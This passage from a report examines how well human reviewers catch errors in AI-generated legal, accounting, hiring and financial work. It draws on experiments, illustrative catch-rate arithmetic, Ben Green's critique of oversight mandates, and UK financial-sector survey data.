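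At launch, Young told Legal Futures that he was watching all the documents the system generated. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling", in which a person would check only some of them, once he was confident in their quality. The firm does not appear to have announced whether it has made this change. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council described all the firm's documents as subject to oversight by a human lawyer, which could mean that a lawyer reads each one or only that a lawyer supervises the process.

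The firm samples documents to limit costs. It had handled more than 600 claims by June 2026, according to Legal Cheek. If each claim produced ten documents and a lawyer spent five minutes on each, reading them all would have taken about 500 hours. A small team could manage that, but 60,000 claims would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for about 30 full-time lawyers. The firm would find that very hard to afford at the prices it charges.

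The SRA's conditions seem to allow sampling, because they make solicitors responsible for every output without requiring them to read each one. The High Court's duty to check legal research is also less of an obstacle to sampling, since the system does not search for case law. But if the rules are changed to require a named professional for each statement of case, a solicitor's name could appear on thousands of documents she has never seen. The Council's recommendation, as the law firms describe it, does not settle whether she can take responsibility for a document without reading it.

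Under risk-based sampling, a lawyer would sensibly read every response to a counterclaim, but might skip a routine letter with the wrong limitation date because it looks safe. The firm should therefore check some routine letters at random, as an auditor should with low-scoring contracts. Otherwise, the debtor may be the first to notice a mistake, and many debtors in small claims have no lawyer.

The firm has some evidence that its documents can be good enough for a trial. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that it won a three-hour trial at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026. The client recovered £7,000 and defeated a counterclaim, paying Garfield about £400 in fees. A human barrister presented the case and called the AI-drafted documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". However, one win is weak evidence of the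 firm's error rate, because the client may simply have had a strong case.

Garfield also helped prepare the witness statements for that trial. If the Council's declaration had applied, the witnesses might have been unable to sign it. Most of the ordinary rules on evidence do not apply to small claims, so the effect on firms like Garfield will depend on how the rule committee drafts the change. A strict version would protect witnesses' own words, but people recovering small debts might have to write their statements without help.

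The question will affect other firms too. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reports that Lawfairy, which offers legal services through technology alone, completed its first consumer case by helping a Swiss national secure a UK visa. On 24 November another AI-based firm, Conclusive Legal, launched a fixed-price litigation service that it calls "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). A firm that charges a fixed price pays for each extra check itself, but much of the loss from an error it misses falls on the client and the other side.

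## Evidence on whether human review catches AI errors

Human reviewers catch some AI errors and miss others, and seem to do better when they know the work well and have information the AI system lacks. But researchers have hardly measured what share of errors accountants, auditors, lenders or lawyers catch. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, examine human review of consumer credit decisions and note that regulators increasingly rely on it despite a lack of empirical understanding. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from other fields, such as consulting and medicine.

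### Biased advice on loans and jobs

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice from AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions using AI recommendations. The recommendations came from either a generic system that discriminated or one that its developers had programmed to be fair.

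According to the European Commission's summary, the participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own biases still affected the results. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

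In an earlier account of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2024) said the participants largely ignored the AI advice, so they did not simply trust the machine too much. The two findings are compatible, because someone who accepts 30 per cent of recommendations regardless of quality is no better at telling good ones from bad than someone who accepts them all.

In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI system. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single file. If a system marks every woman down by a few points, each refusal may look reasonable, and only someone who compares hundreds of files would see the pattern. A factual error can be easier to catch, since one letter can prove that the factory forecast is wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about bias than about factual errors.

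*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that showing a reviewer trusted a system too much requires knowing the right answer. A lender and its software supplier may define a fair decision differently, and it is unclear whether the lender's reviewer has to use the supplier's definition. Article 14's mention of automation bias may therefore be hard to enforce when the complaint is about unfairness.

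*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, reports a more encouraging result. On its measure of gender fairness, where a higher score is fairer, the AI system's recommendations scored at most 0.699, while recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand scored 0.813, and those who looked at the recommendations before searching by hand scored highest. But the recruiters who skipped the recommendations may have differed from the others or had different jobs to fill. The study also measured the balance between men and women, not whether reviewers caught factual errors.

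### Accountants who use AI bookkeeping

In a field study published in 2025, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants. They also worked with a company that sells AI accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI reported large gains, including a 55 per cent increase in weekly client support.

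Senior accountants tended to step in when the software's reported confidence in its outputs dropped, according to Stanford's business school. Junior accountants were more likely to accept outputs at face value, even ones the software had flagged as uncertain. CFO Dive, a trade news site, quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions.

Firms usually give routine checking to junior staff because their time is cheaper. On this evidence, doing so for AI outputs could cost more than it saves, since a confidence warning will not help much if the reviewer does not know what to do next.

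The economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) notes that almost all the accountants in the survey used the partner company's software. The survey may therefore have missed accountants who had avoided AI. Field data also seldom include a list of every error, so it is hard to say what share the accountants caught. In the survey, 62 per cent were concerned about errors and inaccuracy, but this does not necessarily mean they checked more.

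### Lawyers, consultants and call screeners

*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. The tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The researchers counted both false answers and answers whose cited sources did not support them. A lawyer who checks only that a cited case exists will miss the second kind of error. The study tested the tools without a lawyer checking their answers, and the suppliers have since updated their products.

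In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with no AI, with a legal tool that retrieves sources, or with OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model. Students with the legal tool handed in work with roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those with o1-preview handed in work with more. This suggests that a tool built around real sources can keep invented law out of finished work, but the participants were students, and practising lawyers under time pressure might check less.

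A wrong AI answer can mislead people who could have found the right one themselves. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84 per cent of those who worked without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who had GPT-4. Today's models might well solve that problem, but the result still matters for problems they get wrong.

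The best field evidence in favour of human review comes from an American child welfare hotline. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the hotline's software miscalculate some risk scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and other records, which gave them a basis for doubting it. A finance manager who sees only a forecast has no such basis, which is a good reason to give her the contracts file as well.

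### The arithmetic of review

None of these studies gives a catch rate that a finance department or law firm could safely adopt, so all the figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs and 2 per cent of them are wrong, which makes 20 errors. If a reviewer reads every output and catches 60 per cent of the errors, she catches 12 and leaves 8. If she reads only a random sample, the expected number left is:

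errors left = outputs × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

| Illustrative case, 1,000 outputs | Error rate | Share reviewed | Catch rate | Errors | Caught | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 2% | 100% | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| More careful reviewer | 2% | 100% | 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Tired reviewer | 2% | 100% | 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Worse tool | 10% | 100% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
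| Better tool | 1% | 100% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Better tool, less attentive reviewer | 1% | 100% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Random sample | 2% | 25% | 60% | 20 | 3 | 17 |

Reviewing a random sample of 250 outputs takes a quarter of the work of reviewing all 1,000, but it leaves 17 of the 20 errors uncaught instead of 8. The firm can do better by reviewing the 250 riskiest outputs. If those contain 14 of the 20 errors, the reviewer catches about 8, and about 12 of the 20 remain.

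A random sample is still useful for estimating the tool's error rate, but the estimate will be too low because the reviewer misses some errors. If a sample of 250 outputs contains 5 errors and she finds only 3, she will estimate an error rate of 1.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The firm will not know this unless someone else checks her work.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose a tool gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong and a reviewer catches 12 of them. If she also wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 980 sound outputs, she creates about 10 new errors, so the review removes only about 2 overall. If the tool were wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, she would catch 3 errors and still create about 10. Catching a single error that hides a £2 million loss could still justify the review, but a firm cannot assume that a reviewed output is better than an unreviewed one.

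### Why a better tool can make errors harder to find

In the table, halving the tool's error rate still leaves the same number of errors reaching readers if the catch rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent. That is an extreme fall, but there are reasons to expect some decline.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a forecast is a different task, but the monotony is similar. A reviewer who reads 40 outputs a day will come across an error almost daily if 2 per cent are wrong, but only about every two and a half weeks if 0.2 per cent are.

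People may also put in less effort when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because they left more of the work to it.

The catch rate can fall even if the reviewer is as careful as before. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors are obvious, such as totals that do not agree, and 8 are subtle, such as missing letters. The reviewer catches 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 15 per cent of the subtle ones, which comes to 12 errors, or 60 per cent overall. The supplier then changes the tool so that it no longer makes the obvious errors, which cuts its total errors by 60 per cent. The reviewer catches only about 1 of the remaining 8, so the number of errors that reach readers falls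 from 8 to about 7.

Readers are still slightly better off, so the FRC is right to let auditors adjust their review when a tool improves. But a firm that cuts back on review should first measure how well its reviewers catch the new version's errors, because the 60 per cent they caught with the old version is weak evidence of how many they will catch with the new one.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

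Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of people with the research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them.

Building on his first argument, Green says that promising human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable to a government that would otherwise hesitate to use it, without fixing the flaws. When the algorithm causes harm, those who built or bought it can easily blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then let the public review the plan before going ahead.

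How convincing this is depends largely on whether the organisation would still use the tool without the oversight requirement. If it would, a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 errors is better than none, provided she does not create many new ones. If it would not, the same reviewer has helped to put the 8 errors she missed into circulation.

Green's argument about governments does not fully apply to company accounts, because directors cannot pass their responsibility to the manager who checked a forecast. Within the company, though, she may well take the blame for missing the letter, even if her employer gave her 300 forecasts to check in a day. The European Commission has partly addressed Green's objection by refusing to treat human approval as a reason to exempt a system from the AI Act's high-risk rules, but it has not asked for evidence that the approval catches errors.

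### Which remedies researchers have tested

Defenders of human review usually reply that firms can improve it by training reviewers, having them form their own view before seeing the AI's output, planting errors to test them, and measuring how often they override the system. Researchers have tested the first two methods more directly than the others, with mixed results.

**Training** does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. The Boston consultants who received an overview of how to use GPT-4 did worse on the misleading problem than those who received only the tool, although the overview taught prompt writing rather than error detection. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who saw correct advice scored about 85 per cent on diagnosis, compared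 with about 73 per cent for those who saw wrong advice in half the cases. Practice with failures may work better than warnings. In a laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had experienced the system's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed it when it was wrong.

**Independent judgement** has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people AI advice on choosing healthier meals. One version asked them to decide before seeing the advice, and another made them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but did not eliminate it. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake. An accountant who made her own forecast first would lose most of the time the tool was meant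 to save, so a firm might reserve this for large or unusual figures. A quicker option is for her to list the contracts and events she expects to matter before she opens the AI forecast.

**Seeded errors** are mistakes that a firm plants in AI output to see how many a reviewer catches. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. No published trial appears to have tested the method on people who check AI-drafted accounts, advice or court documents. A firm could still use it to measure a reviewer's catch rate, but would need to plant enough errors to get a useful estimate. If a reviewer finds 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If she finds 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. The planted errors must resemble real ones, including omissions, and the firm must remove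 them before anyone relies on the output.

Override rates are easy to collect but are of little use on their own. If 20 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, a reviewer who catches 12 of them and wrongly changes 10 sound outputs makes 22 overrides, the same number as a reviewer who catches all 20 and wrongly changes 2. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often went against the AI advice and still failed to prevent discrimination. A firm therefore needs to check a sample of both overrides and approvals to find out which were right.

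Deliberately adding errors to AI output to see whether reviewers catch them comes closest to the evidence Green asks for, because it tests a firm's own reviewers on the tool they use. Oddly, regulators who rely on human review rarely ask for such a test.

### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA, gives some idea of how firms oversee AI, but its main figures don't measure how many errors their staff catch.

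DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives figures, from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, for agents that do more than support human decisions:

- 46 per cent of firms had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules
- 22 per cent had agents that need human approval for certain actions
- 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

Agents that act within set rules were about twice as common as agents that stop for approval, though a firm could report more than one kind. Many firms therefore already rely on rules written in advance for some actions, but they are more cautious about sensitive ones. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to within a year, for purposes such as making trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. For automated messages to customers, the figure was 34 per cent, including 16 per cent that already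 used agents this way.

Firms put more effort into approving a system than into monitoring it afterwards. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes widespread human approval and review before deployment. DIGIT reports that only around half of firms said they did ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, although 94 per cent had a firm-wide AI policy. Approval before launch cannot show whether a supplier's update has changed the errors a tool makes or whether reviewers have stopped paying attention.

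Reviewers may also know little about the tools they oversee. Lewis Silkin reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated highly material.

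Some firms doubt that human review can keep up. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at three meetings in late 2025, banks and insurers said agentic AI was challenging the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. These firms have a commercial interest in fewer manual checks, but they have a point, at least about tools that produce more outputs than anyone can read attentively.

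The survey is a weak guide to the whole industry. It covered 105 firms, so the 2 per cent that reported broadly autonomous agents is about two firms. Even if the firms had been chosen at random, the 46 per cent figure could be off by about ten percentage points, and firms with more developed AI programmes may have been more willing to answer. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43 per cent of all those reported. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75 per cent of firms used AI, compared with 86 per cent in 2026, but the regulators changed the scope of the questions and a different group of firms replied.
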